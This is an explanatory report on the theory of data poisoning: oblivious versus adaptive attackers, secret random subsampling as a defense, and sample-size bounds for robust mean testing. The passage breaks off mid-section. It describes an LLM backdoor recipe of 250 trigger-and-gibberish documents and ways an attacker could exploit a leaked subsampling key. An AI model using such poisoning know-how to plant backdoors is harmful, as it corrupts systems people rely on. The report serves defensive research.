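# Private Randomness as a Defense Against Adaptive Data Poisoning

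## What the poisoner knows, and when

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning system through its training data, the examples from which a learning algorithm builds a model. The attacker inserts new examples or alters existing ones. The attacker may want to ruin the model in general, to cause an error on one chosen test example (targeted poisoning), or to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

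Language models have made the attack more practical because their developers gather training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the text included 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (word fragments).

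Theorists mostly measure the attacker by the corruption budget η, the fraction of training examples the attacker may corrupt. With η = 1% and 10,000 examples, the attacker may corrupt 100. The backdoor experiments give some reason for caution about this measure, because a tiny η can still do damage, and a fault that doesn't affect ordinary inputs would barely show up in a guarantee about average error. They also give reason for caution about secrecy, because an attacker could follow the recipe for those 250 documents without seeing any of the rest of the training data.

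### Procedure, data, draws

What an attacker can do with its budget depends on whether it knows the procedure, the clean data, and the learner's draws. The procedure includes the learning algorithm, the rules for cleaning the data, and the rule by which the learner makes any random choices. The clean data is the sample the learner would have received without interference. The draws are the outcomes of the learner's random choices.

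Security researchers usually grade an attacker's knowledge on a single scale. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings that the developer fixes before training). A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The scale doesn't separately account for knowledge of random draws. Security researchers also call an attack "adaptive" when the attacker knows which defenses are in place. The statistical literature instead calls an adversary adaptive if it sees the clean sample before choosing how to corrupt it, and this report uses that meaning from here on.

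Theorists nearly always assume that the attacker knows the learner's procedure. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, for example, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) give even their weaker attacker full knowledge of the learner's algorithm and of the true distribution of the data. This is prudent, since methods get published and code leaks. The learner can still try to hide its training data and its random draws. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) mention secrecy of the training data as a possible partial defense, though a learner that collects public web pages can hardly rely on it. The random draws are easier to keep secret because the learner generates them itself and can wait to do so until the attacker has finished.

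This report considers an attacker that knows the learner's procedure but not its random draws. A learner can randomize which collected points it trains on, which items it keeps from a stream, how it divides data among models that then vote, what order it trains in, when it copies a web page, and where it sets the threshold of an outlier filter. Draws are private if the attacker must act without knowing them, and public if it sees them before acting. A random seed written into published code therefore makes the draws public, however random they look. NIST also lists the random number generator among the pieces of code that an attacker might tamper with, which would reveal the draws to the attacker. In targeted poisoning, what a learner can guarantee depends on whether its draws are private or public.

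### Who moves first

The standard attackers differ in when they commit to a corruption and in what they may change. Defining one of them requires a measure of how far a distribution has moved. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are at distance 0.01. Equivalently, and often more usefully, the distance is the smallest possible probability that two draws, one from each distribution, differ when they are generated jointly. Moving a distribution by η thus amounts to altering each clean point with probability η, under a rule fixed in advance.

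| Attacker | When it commits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Before the sample exists | Picks one distribution of bad points; each point comes from it with probability η and from the true distribution otherwise |
| Oblivious, general form | Before the sample exists | Picks any distribution within total variation distance η of the true one |
| Malicious noise | Point by point, as the sample arrives | Overwrites the points that chance makes available, each with probability η |
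| Nasty noise, or strong contamination | After seeing the whole sample | Replaces an η fraction of its own choosing |

An oblivious adversary commits to its attack before the sample is drawn, though it may know the algorithm and the distribution. Definitions vary. The table gives the general form, which Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, treat as the counterpart of nasty noise. In Canonne and colleagues' version, the attacker chooses ηn positions in a sample of n and the values to put there, and then the remaining points are drawn. The attacker can coordinate those values, which Huber's model rules out. But it chooses positions blindly, so it cannot select which good points to destroy, whereas the general form permits a rule such as "whenever a large value turns up, replace it with a small one".

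An adaptive adversary is at least as strong as an oblivious one, because it can ignore what it sees in the sample and follow the oblivious attacker's rule. However, a rule that alters each point with probability η will sometimes alter slightly more than an η fraction of the sample, which exceeds a strict budget. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which studies how to decide which of two known distributions produced a sample, handles this by slightly reducing the oblivious attacker's budget.

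Huber's attacker can add points but cannot choose which clean ones remain. The adaptive version inspects the clean sample before choosing what to add. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) write in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that this is what people in security and machine learning commonly mean by "data poisoning". The model fits the web fairly well, since most people can put up a new page but few can take down somebody else's.

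Malicious noise falls between the other noise models. The attacker is partly adaptive, since it knows every point that has arrived so far but none still to come, and chance determines which points it may corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this restriction to random points can matter. In its construction, the learner has to recover a secret key from examples that each reveal one bit of it. A malicious attacker can add an example that contradicts an honest one, but the learner then sees the contradiction and knows not to trust that bit. A nasty attacker can replace the honest example with a false one, so the learner sees no contradiction.

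From this they prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the two noise rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. For some classes of functions, a fast algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, but no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy against nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. This result holds when the inputs follow one fixed distribution. If the learner must succeed on every input distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent for fast algorithms. Comparing malicious with nasty noise is a poor way to measure how much seeing the data helps the poisoner, because the two also differ in whether the poisoner can choose which examples to corrupt.

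### Another use of the word "oblivious"

In work on regression, "oblivious noise" often refers more narrowly to corruption of the responses that is independent of the inputs. Calling it covariate-independent noise distinguishes it from the oblivious adversary above.

Suppose 1,000 points lie on the line y = 2x, with the inputs x spread over a continuous range, and an attacker corrupts 600 of the responses. If the noise is covariate-independent, the attacker chooses in advance how much to add to each response, without regard to x. If the attacker adds 5 every time, the 600 points move to a parallel line, and the slope is still easy to see. Varying the amounts does not help, because the 400 untouched points all have the ratio y/x = 2, while the corrupted points share no common ratio. The slope could be recovered even if only ten points were clean.

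An oblivious adversary with the same budget can do much more damage. Before any data exist, it commits to the rule "with probability 0.6, replace the response by −3x". Roughly 600 points then lie on a line with slope −3, and a learner that fits the larger group gets the wrong answer. The adversary never sees an input, but its rule depends on x, which covariate-independence forbids.

The theorems are stronger when the noise is fixed before the inputs are sampled. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) studies this case, and allows the noise to be arbitrary outside a clean fraction 1−η, which may be small. Its estimator penalizes small errors by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. For n examples with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the estimator's squared error is at most of order d/((1−η)²n), so it shrinks to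 zero as data accumulate even if nearly all responses are corrupt. d'Orsi and colleagues note that if the noise is chosen adaptively, a unique answer exists only while fewer than half the responses are outliers. When the uncorrupted responses are exact, *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of examples needed at order d/(1−η) with unlimited computing time, and d/(1−η)² for the best fast algorithms known. Results of this kind do not cover a poisoner who can write input and response together.

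### The order of "for every" and "probably"

Blanc and colleagues' 2022 paper on adaptivity describes the gap between oblivious and adaptive attackers as a matter of word order. An oblivious guarantee is that, for every corruption, the algorithm probably succeeds, while an adaptive guarantee is that, probably, the algorithm succeeds against every corruption. An oblivious attacker picks a corruption before the sample is drawn, but an adaptive attacker picks one after seeing the sample, so the algorithm fails if any available corruption defeats it.

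A counting rule in one of the paper's footnotes shows how wide the gap can be. The rule accepts a toss of 10,000 fair coins if the number of heads is divisible by 100. Without tampering, this happens about 1% of the time, because the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by fifty or so, enough to make all the remainders on division by 100 almost equally likely. Now suppose an attacker with η = 1%, or 100 coins, tries to force acceptance.

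An oblivious attacker decides in advance how to set the first 100 coins. Only the number of heads among them, j, matters. The other 9,900 coins are still fair, and their total is about as unpredictable as the total of 10,000 fair coins, so the probability of acceptance stays between 0.98% and 1.02% for every j. The attacker could instead bias every coin slightly, to anything from 49% to 51% heads, which stays within total variation distance 0.01 of a fair coin, but this gives it no more influence over the probability of acceptance.

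An adaptive attacker sees the other 9,900 coins before it chooses j. If they show 4,963 heads, it sets j = 37, which brings the total to 5,000, and the rule accepts. For every possible outcome of those coins, some j from 0 to 99 works, so the attacker can guarantee acceptance by changing at most 100 coins. (If it can choose which coins to change, it needs at most 50, because every number is within 50 of a multiple of 100.) Each of the hundred plans fails about 99 times in 100 when the attacker has to choose it without seeing the other coins, but the plans succeed on different outcomes and together cover every outcome.

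The remainder of a count is an artificial example, and the order of moves matters far less for many ordinary computations. If the rule reported the share of heads instead, an adaptive attacker could raise it by 0.01, and an oblivious attacker could raise it by the same amount on average by biasing the coins. More generally, Blanc and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms, which consult the data only through estimated averages, behave about the same against either kind of attacker. An adaptive attacker is the greater danger when an algorithm's output depends on fine details of the sample, because an attacker can tune those details only if it sees them.

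When the learner keeps its random draws private, the attacker must choose its corruption without knowing them. The guarantee is then that, with high probability over the data, the algorithm has a high probability of succeeding over its own draws, whatever corruption the attacker chooses. If the learner publishes its draws in advance, the attacker can fit its corruption to both the data and the draws, so the guarantee becomes that, with high probability over both, the algorithm succeeds against every corruption. Blanc and Valiant prove that a learner that collects enough extra data and trains on a secret random subsample of it can limit an adaptive attacker to roughly the power of an oblivious one.

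## Training on a random subsample of a larger poisoned dataset

A learner whose algorithm needs n data points can collect a larger pool of m points, wait until the attacker has finished corrupting it, and then train on n points drawn uniformly at random without replacement. This draw is called a subsampling filter. It leaves the algorithm unchanged, so a fast algorithm stays fast. An attacker that has read every point in the pool still cannot tell which ones the algorithm will use.

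In 2022, Blanc and colleagues asked whether, for a fixed type of corruption such as adding or deleting points, every algorithm A has a counterpart A′ that behaves against adaptive attackers about as A behaves against oblivious ones. They conjectured that putting a subsampling filter in front of A always achieves this, and that the pool size m need only be polynomial in n and in the logarithm of the number of possible data points, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write down one point. The limit on m matters because a pool about as large as the set of all possible data points makes the two attackers equivalent anyway, but few learners could use a pool that large.

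### Averages, additions and a conditional result

Statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages, need no filter, so A′ is A run on enough data. If A uses k averages, each estimated to within a tolerance τ, a sample of order (k log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/τ² is enough. With probability 1−δ over the clean sample, any answers an adaptive attacker can cause by corrupting it are within τ of answers that some oblivious attacker could cause.

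The proof first considers the highest value to which an adaptive attacker can push a single average on a given sample. Swapping one clean point for another changes this value by at most order 1/n, so it is rarely far from its expectation. An oblivious attacker can push the average at least as high as that expectation by mixing everything the adaptive attacker would produce over all possible samples and committing to that mixture as its corrupted distribution. For k averages, a geometric argument shows that if the oblivious attacker can't achieve a set of answers, there is a weighted average of those answers that it can't achieve either. The argument for a single average then applies.

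As far as Blanc and colleagues knew in 2022, every algorithm proven robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form. For those algorithms, a subsampling filter only discards data.

For additive noise, where the attacker inserts points but leaves the clean ones alone, Blanc and colleagues proved the conjecture for all algorithms. The pool must be of order n⁴ log|X|/ε², where |X| is the number of possible data points and ε is the permitted gap between the two attackers' chances of success. If the attacker had to insert one particular set of points, that set would do noticeably better than an oblivious attack only on rare clean pools, and the probability of such a pool shrinks exponentially as the pool grows. But the number of sets to choose from also grows exponentially. Blanc and colleagues therefore replace the inserted set with about n²/ε points picked from it at random, each copied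 many times. A subsample of n points looks the same as before unless it includes two copies of one point, which happens with probability at most ε. The number of these simplified sets does not grow with the pool, so with a large enough pool, it is unlikely that any of them does noticeably better than an oblivious attack.

This theorem bears on an earlier separation between oblivious and adaptive attackers. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression that selects features by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. They constructed a feature selection problem on which the Lasso withstands oblivious attackers with high probability but is highly vulnerable to adaptive ones. Before the data exist, an attacker cannot tell the irrelevant features apart. Once it has the dataset,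 it can search for an "unstable" feature, one that is open to attack in that particular sample. Blanc and colleagues point out that the same Lasso method would succeed if it first subsampled its data. Intuitively, this is because instability arises from chance variation in the sample. That variation is small in a large pool, while the subsample adds larger variation of its own that the attacker cannot see.

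Blanc and colleagues also proved that if anything neutralizes adaptivity for an algorithm A, subsampling does. Suppose some A′ manages it with r points. Then one could estimate an oblivious attacker's best success rate against A from clean data alone: draw several fresh samples of r points, find the worst corruption of each for A′, and average the results. (The search might take forever, but only the amount of data matters here.) Now put A behind a filter and let an adaptive attacker loose on the pool. It knows the pool but not the draw, so it is in exactly the position of an oblivious attacker for whom the true distribution is "a random point from this pool". (The correspondence is exact because the 2022 version of the filter draws with replacement.)

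If this attacker could do much better than an oblivious attacker facing the real distribution, the estimate would differ between points from the pool and fresh points. But a modest number of draws from a large pool looks just like fresh data unless some point is drawn twice, which is rare once the pool is much larger than r². The full bound on the pool size is of order r² log²(1/ε)/ε⁵.

The case of deletions remained open. An attacker that may delete half of a pool of m points has about 2^m ways to do so, and a plan made in advance, such as "delete the third and ninth points", is of little use because the attacker doesn't yet know what those points are. Replacing all possible attacks with a short list therefore fails for deletions.

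### One theorem for every type of corruption

Blanc and Valiant settled the question for all types of corruption in a paper first posted in October 2024. They describe each type by a function ρ, where ρ(x, y) is the cost of changing a data point x into y. Leaving a point unchanged has zero cost, and a forbidden change has infinite cost. An adaptive attacker sees the sample and may make any changes whose average cost per point is at most 1. An oblivious attacker commits to a possibly randomized rule for changing points, whose expected cost on a fresh point is at most 1. If every change has cost 1/η, both limits amount to the corruption budget η. With η = 1%, for example, each change has cost 100, so the adaptive attacker can change at most one point in every hundred.

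| Type of corruption | Permitted changes | Cost of a change | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty noise | Any point to any value | 1/η | Number of possible data points |
| Flipping labels, with two labels | The label only | 1/η | 2 |
| Deleting points | Any point to a blank | 1/η | 2 |
| Adding points | A blank to any value | 0 | About the number of possible data points |

To model added points, the clean data contain blanks at rate η, which the attacker fills in. K is the largest number of values the attacker can give any one point, counting its original value. If the attacker can only keep or delete each point, K = 2.

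Comparing attackers also requires a standard for when two algorithms behave alike. A test is any yes-or-no question about an algorithm's output, such as whether the trained spam filter misclassifies more than 5% of mail. A against the oblivious attacker is ε-equivalent to A′ against the adaptive one if, for every test and every true distribution, the highest probabilities of a "yes" that the two attackers can cause differ by at most ε. So if no oblivious attacker can make A produce a bad spam filter with probability above 2%, no adaptive attacker can make A′ do so with probability above 2% + ε. The lowest probabilities also differ by at most ε, because the opposite of a test is also a test.

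The theorem of Blanc and Valiant is that a pool of

m = O(n⁴(ln K)²/ε⁴)

makes A with a subsampling filter ε-equivalent to A in this sense, for every algorithm and every cost function. The definition assumes a private draw, since the adaptive attacker has to settle on one corrupted pool for all draws.

When K is small, the bound does not depend on the size of the set of possible data points. Agnostic learning, for example, is a standard model in which a fixed rule mislabels at most a fraction η of inputs. Papers on the subject often motivate it by describing an attacker that looks through the sample and flips labels, but this is a different, adaptive model. With two labels, K = 2, so the theorem makes the two models equivalent up to the size of the pool, however complicated the inputs are.

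With nasty noise, K can be very large. For points with d coordinates of b bits each, ln K is about 0.69bd. With 100 coordinates of 32 bits, the factor (ln K)² is about ten million times what it is for K = 2. On an infinite domain, the bound may not give a finite pool size, and a better proof could not always fix this. Blanc and Valiant cite work by Lechner and colleagues on a class of distributions that is learnable from finitely many samples when an oblivious attacker adds points, but not when an adaptive attacker does.

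### Imitating an attacker that has seen the pool

One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. An adaptive attacker can copy an oblivious one, and if that would exceed its budget on a given pool, it can skip some of the points the oblivious attacker would corrupt. It has to skip at most 5√m points on average. The subsample includes a skipped point with probability at most 5n/√m, which is at most ε when m ≥ 25n²/ε².

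The hard half is to prove that the adaptive attacker does no better than the best oblivious one. Blanc and Valiant show with a small example that this cannot be proved by constructing, for each adaptive attacker, one oblivious attacker that feeds the algorithm nearly the same data. The true data are fair coin tosses, the attacker may change half of them, and the algorithm sees a random subsample of n = 2. The adaptive attacker counts the heads and tails in the pool and flips the coins in the minority, so the pool becomes all heads or all tails with equal probability. However large the pool, the two subsampled coins always agree, and they are heads half the time.

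An oblivious attacker produces independent coins that each land heads with some probability p. Two such coins always agree only if p is 0 or 1, and then they always land tails or always land heads. For every p, the pair's distribution is more than 0.41 in total variation distance from the adaptive attacker's.

An oblivious attacker can reproduce the adaptive attack exactly by first tossing its own coin and then committing to "all heads" or "all tails". The coin gives it no extra power, because if a random choice among several attacks succeeds with probability 30%, at least one of them succeeds with probability at least 30%, and the attacker could have committed to that one from the start. Which one it is may depend on the algorithm and the test, but the attacker knows the algorithm and its own aim. It is therefore enough to show that every adaptive attack, after subsampling, looks like a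 random mixture of oblivious attacks.

To find the mixture, Blanc and Valiant divide the attacker's possible corrupted pools into cases and match each case with one oblivious attack. Within each case, the n subsampled points must be nearly independent, as they are under an oblivious attack, and must follow a distribution close to one that the oblivious attacker is allowed to choose.

Very fine and very coarse divisions both fail. If every possible pool is its own case, the sampled points are nearly independent, since drawing n points from a fixed pool differs from drawing independently by at most order n²/m. But the points can take at most m values, and if the true data range over vastly more, no oblivious attacker has the budget to restrict them to so few. If all pools form a single case, the attacker stays within budget, because a random point from the corrupted pool has an average cost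 of at most 1, but the points may depend on one another, as the coins did.

As a middle course, the analysis picks k points of the corrupted pool at random and treats each combination of their values as a separate case. Physicists and computer scientists call this step pinning, and the learner never performs it. In the coin example, pinning one coin is enough. If it shows heads, all the others do too, so no randomness remains and the coins count as independent.

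Pinning works in general because the points carry only limited information about one another. Mutual information measures how much learning one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and at most ln K if one can take only K values. The clean points are independent, so any dependence in the corrupted pool comes from the attacker's choices, and at each point the attacker chooses among at most K values. A corrupted point therefore carries, on average, little more than ln K of information about the others.

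If the n subsampled points still depend on one another after some number of pins, further pins reveal more about them, and this cannot go on indefinitely. The dependence remaining after 0 pins, 1 pin, 2 pins and so on sums to at most about n² ln K. So after at least one of the first k steps, the remaining dependence is at most about (n² ln K)/k, and the n points are within about n√(ln K/(2k)) of being independent in total variation distance.

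More pins bring the points closer to independence but make it harder to stay within the budget. The pinned values also reveal something about the clean pool, so conditional on them, the clean points no longer follow the true distribution exactly. But the k pins give at most k ln K nats of information about the other clean points, and this is spread over nearly m points. The distribution of a single point therefore shifts by only about √(k ln K/(2m)), and the error for n points is at most n times that.

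The theorem follows from bounding each of these errors by ε/2. Ignoring smaller terms, near-independence requires k = 2n² ln K/ε², and the budget then gives m = 4n⁴(ln K)²/ε⁴. Earlier versions of the pinning argument would have replaced K with the number of possible data points, so Blanc and Valiant had to strengthen the argument to cover cases such as deletion from an infinite domain.

### The counting rule behind a filter

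The rule from the previous section accepts 10,000 coin tosses if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An adaptive attacker with η = 1% can always force acceptance. Suppose instead that the learner collects m = 1,000,000 tosses, the attacker changes up to 10,000 of them, and the learner applies the rule to a secret random subsample of n = 10,000.

Every coin is equally likely to be drawn, so the attacker can influence the outcome only through the total number of heads in the pool, which it can set anywhere from about 490,000 to about 510,000. The number of heads in the subsample averages a hundredth of that total. The draw makes the number vary around that average by about fifty, which is about as much as fresh tosses vary. So whatever total the attacker chooses, the probability of acceptance stays between 0.98% and 1.02%, the same range that the oblivious attacker could reach without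 a filter.

A much smaller pool of m = 20,000 coins would almost be enough. The number of heads in the subsample would still vary by about 35, and the attacker could not push the probability of acceptance above 1.2%. The general theorem would require a pool of order 5 × 10²³ coins to guarantee an error of at most ε = 0.01, because it has to cover every algorithm, including ones built to exploit the filter's weaknesses. The counting rule is easy to protect because a little randomness in the draw makes the remainder unpredictable.

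### How large a pool the theorem requires

Even for modest problems, the bound gives an impractically large pool. Take n = 1,000, K = 2 and ε = 0.1, which allows the adaptive attacker an advantage of ten percentage points. Then n⁴ = 10¹², (ln 2)² = 0.48 and 1/ε⁴ = 10⁴, so m is about 5 × 10¹⁵ before constants, and the factor of 4 derived above raises it to about 2 × 10¹⁶. At one kilobyte per point, even the smaller figure is five exabytes, and the learner would train on only one megabyte of it. Doubling n or halving ε makes the pool sixteen times larger. If the attacker can only add points, the 2022 bound for 32-bit data points and the same n and ε is about 2,000 times smaller than the general bound, but it is still about 2 × 10¹⁵ points before constants.

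The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at any pool size a learner could realistically collect, though it doesn't show that smaller pools fail. Some growth is unavoidable, since Gaussian mean testing needs at least about n^(4/3) points against an adaptive attacker when n are enough against an oblivious one, but this lower bound is far below n⁴.

Blanc and Valiant nevertheless recommend trying subsampling when it is unclear which kind of attacker to prepare for. Neither their paper nor the 2022 one reports an experiment, so this advice rests on the theorems and the intuition behind them. A learner that trains on 10,000 of its million points also gives up 99% of its data, and its estimate of a simple average becomes ten times less precise. Subsampling has no offsetting benefit for averages, but feature selection is a better candidate for it.

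Blanc and Valiant argue that their approach still has an advantage where a statistical query algorithm might exist, because a learner can filter the input to any algorithm without understanding how the algorithm works. A statistical query algorithm can be hard to find, and the amount of data it needs has no fixed relation to n. Some tasks with efficient solutions have no efficient statistical query algorithm.

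### If the draw leaks

Neither paper analyzes an attacker that learns the draw before it acts, but the result follows from the definitions. The attacker may corrupt ηm points, and knowing the draw lets it concentrate them on the n points used for training. The corrupted share of the training data then rises from about η to ηm/n, or to 100% if that is smaller.

With m = 1,000,000, n = 10,000 and η = 1%, the attacker can corrupt 10,000 points, so if it knows the draw it can replace the entire subsample. If the draw stays secret, about 100 of the 10,000 training points are corrupt. Had the learner collected only 10,000 points and used them all, an adaptive attacker could have corrupted only 100. A leaked subsample is therefore much worse than no subsample. Pools of the size in the theorem are even more vulnerable. With n = 1,000 and m = 5 × 10¹⁵, an attacker that knows the draw can control all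 the training data by corrupting only two points in every ten trillion.

A partial leak does damage in proportion to how much it reveals. If the attacker in the first example learns only that the draw will come from a certain 100,000 points, it can corrupt 10% of them, and about 10% of the subsample is then corrupt. A smaller pool limits the harm from a leak. With m = 20,000, which was enough to protect the counting rule, even a complete leak lets the attacker corrupt only 2% of the training data. The risk of a leak is therefore a reason to keep m/n low, although the theorem gives a reason to raise it.

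An attacker that can only add points may gain somewhat less from a leak, depending on how the learner selects the subsample. Suppose the learner hashes each document's text with a secret key and keeps the document if the result falls in the lowest 1% of the range. An attacker with the key can reword each of its 10,000 documents until its hash falls in that range, which takes about a hundred tries per document. The learner also keeps about 9,900 of the other 990,000 documents, so roughly half of the training set is poison.

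The learner needs to keep its random draw secret only until the attacker has finished changing the data. It can then publish the draw, for example so that others can check that it chose the subsample at random, provided it makes a fresh draw for any data that an attacker can still change.

### Hiding the data or hiding the draw

Blanc and Valiant also use their theorem to assess how much it helps to hide a dataset from the attacker. Hiding the data turns an adaptive attacker into an oblivious one. They conclude that private data does not give much more robustness than public data, since the two kinds of attacker are equivalent up to the size of the pool.

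This holds only for a learner that has the extra data and keeps its draw private. If a learner applies the counting rule to all its data, the chance of acceptance is 1% when the data is secret and 100% when it isn't. With a filter in place, the learner can publish the whole pool, even before the attacker acts, and the chance stays near 1% as long as the draw is secret.

The words "not much more" also depend on treating any polynomial increase in data as small, as is usual in complexity theory. By that convention, a pool of 5 × 10¹⁵ points for a sample of 1,000 can count as equivalent. A learner that cannot enlarge its pool that far may still gain much from hiding its data.

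A learner needs only a small secret to hide which points it draws. Specifying 10,000 of a million points takes about 81,000 random bits, or ten kilobytes. In practice, the learner can generate these bits from a 256-bit secret key with a cryptographic random number generator, and no attacker with realistic computing power could tell the result from a truly random draw.

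## Gaussian mean testing and the cost in extra data

A better proof might shrink the n⁴ pool in Blanc and Valiant's theorem, but lower bounds limit how far. Some tasks need more data against an adaptive attacker whatever method the learner uses. Gaussian mean testing is the best-studied of these tasks.

The learner receives n points in d dimensions and must decide whether each point is pure noise or noise plus a fixed vector μ, which is the same for every point and has length at least α. The noise in each coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Engineers face this problem when they look for a weak signal in white noise.

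A simple test adds up the points and measures the length of the total. If the mean μ is zero, the squared length is about nd, with fluctuations of order n√d. A mean of length α adds about α²n², which is detectable once n is larger than about √d/α². Estimating μ takes far more data, of order d/α², because the learner can detect that the total is too long without learning the direction of μ.

When d = 1,000,000 and α = 0.1, the simple test needs about 100,000 points (ignoring constants, as in all the sample sizes below). The squared length of their total is about 10¹¹, and a signal adds 10⁸. Suppose an adaptive attacker replaces a single point with a vector of length 1,000 in the same direction as the total of all the others. This adds about 6 × 10⁸ to the squared length, six times as much as a real signal would. The learner can't throw the point out for being too long, because clean points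 also have length about 1,000.

An oblivious attacker doesn't know which way the total will point. In a million dimensions, any direction it picks in advance will be almost perpendicular to the total, so its one point typically changes the squared length by less than a hundredth of the signal. The attacker could instead plant ten copies of one vector, which reinforce each other enough to imitate a signal, but a learner can easily find and remove such similar points.

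### What each attacker costs

Canonne and colleagues determined how many points the best possible test needs against each attacker, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Their formulas apply when η is somewhat smaller than α. An attacker with a larger budget can hide the signal completely, no matter how much data the test uses.

| Task and attacker | Order of the sample size | d = 10⁶, α = 0.1, η = 0.01 |
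|---|---|---|
| Testing, no attacker | √d/α² | 100,000 |
| Testing, oblivious | Largest of √d/α², dη³/α⁴ and the smaller of (dη)^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dη/α² | 215,000 |
| Testing, adaptive | Larger of √d/α² and dη²/α⁴ | 1,000,000 |
| Estimating μ, either attacker | d/α² | 100,000,000 |

In this example, the learner needs almost five times as many points against an attacker that sees the data as against one that doesn't. The ratio depends heavily on the parameters. If η is below about 0.3%, neither attacker raises the requirement above 100,000 points. If d is ten billion or more, with α and η unchanged, the ratio is 1/η, or 100. Measured as a power of n, the gap is widest when α and η are both close to 1/√d. The learner then needs about n = d^(3/2) points against an oblivious attacker and about d², which is n^(4/3), against an adaptive one.

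The lower bound for the adaptive case holds even if the attacker can only add points. The gap is therefore not explained by the adaptive attacker's ability to delete good points of its choice, which the oblivious attacker in this model lacks.

The difference comes from how the bad points line up with the good ones. With 215,000 points, a signal adds about 4.6 × 10⁸ to the squared length. An adaptive attacker who controls 2,150 of the points can tilt each one slightly toward or away from the total of the good points. Together, the tilts can have an effect of about 10⁹ before the bad points look more unusual than the most extreme group of 2,150 clean ones. If the attacker has to fix its points first, the good total falls in a random direction relative to them, so the tilts mostly cancel and the effect is only about 2 × 10⁷. In general, seeing the data multiplies the effect by √(ηn), the square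 root of the number of bad points.

An oblivious attacker can still do some harm when there is a signal, because it knows μ. It can shift each bad point by α/η, here ten standard deviations, in the direction opposite μ, so that the bad points cancel the signal in the total. A shift of that size is hard to detect in a million dimensions, because it adds only 100 to a squared length of about 1,000,000 that already varies by more than 1,000.

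To catch this, Canonne and colleagues' test also measures the variance of the points along the direction of their sum. The shifted points increase this variance by about α⁴n/(ηd). The random error in a variance estimated from n points is about 1/√n, and the increase equals this error when n = (dη)^(2/3)/α^(8/3), which is the 215,000 in the table.

### Splitting the sample

All this assumes that the bad points do not reinforce each other much more than clean points would. The learner has to enforce that by filtering, but the usual filters in robust statistics use all the data to identify and remove suspicious groups, along with some good points that resemble them. Which good points remain then depends on where the bad points are, even though the attacker never saw the data. The test assumes there is no such dependence.

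Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample at random into two parts, U and V. Using only U, the learner looks for a few directions in which small groups of points line up suspiciously. It then removes every point in V that extends unusually far in one of those directions and keeps the rest of V. The good points in V had no influence on the choice of directions, so each has a standard normal coordinate along any one of them. The learner sets the cutoff at a multiple of √(log n), high enough that it will probably remove no good points. The good points in V are then as independent of the bad ones as if the learner had drawn them after filtering.

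The filter must also work on the bad points in V, which the learner didn't use to build it. A random split divides any large group of bad points about evenly, so a group that would cause trouble in V almost certainly has points in U too. The proof has to cover every filter that the learner might derive from U. The number of possible filters is low because a small fraction of a suspicious group is enough to identify the direction in which the group lines up. The full procedure repeats the split several times, for larger and larger groups.

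The split must be random and kept private. An attacker that knew it in advance could put all its bad points in V, and U would then contain no sign of them. But privacy is not enough against an adaptive attacker, which has already made its bad points depend on the good ones. Splitting the data does not remove that dependence.

### Fast algorithms and secret data

The search for suspicious groups takes exponential time, since a sample of 215,000 points has far too many subsets to check one by one. Canonne and colleagues found strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do as well. They proved that any "low-degree" test, meaning one that bases its decision on a low-degree polynomial in the data, needs at least the larger of √d/α² and dη²/α⁴ points, even against Huber contamination, the weakest attacker. An earlier reduction by Brennan and Bresler also suggests that the problem is hard for fast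 algorithms, because it links the problem to finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network, which researchers believe to be hard.

The same paper gives a test against adaptive attackers that needs no more data than this, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time quadratic in the input size. So a learner with realistic computing power probably needs about a million points in the example whether or not the attacker sees the data. A fast test outside the low-degree class could change this conclusion.

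Estimating μ takes no more samples against an adaptive attacker than against a non-adaptive one, even with unlimited computing time. According to Canonne and colleagues, the same seems to be true of estimating covariances and of linear regression. Estimation already requires so much data that adaptivity doesn't add to the requirement. Whenever η is below α, d/α² is larger than dη²/α⁴, so a learner with enough data to estimate μ also has enough for mean testing against an adaptive attacker.

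These results weaken Canonne and colleagues' case for secret training data as a partial defense. In the example, secrecy would let the learner do without 785,000 of a million points, but only if it could run an exponential search. For fast tests, and for estimation, secrecy probably reduces the sample size little or not at all. Secrecy helps more when the learner has to use a fragile method. An attacker can defeat the simple test with one well-placed point, but must see the data to know where to place it.

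### Deleting the duplicates

Blanc and Valiant prove a wider gap for a much simpler task. Each data point is a label drawn uniformly at random from an unknown set, and the learner estimates how many labels the set contains. The attacker can delete half of the data but can't invent or alter labels.

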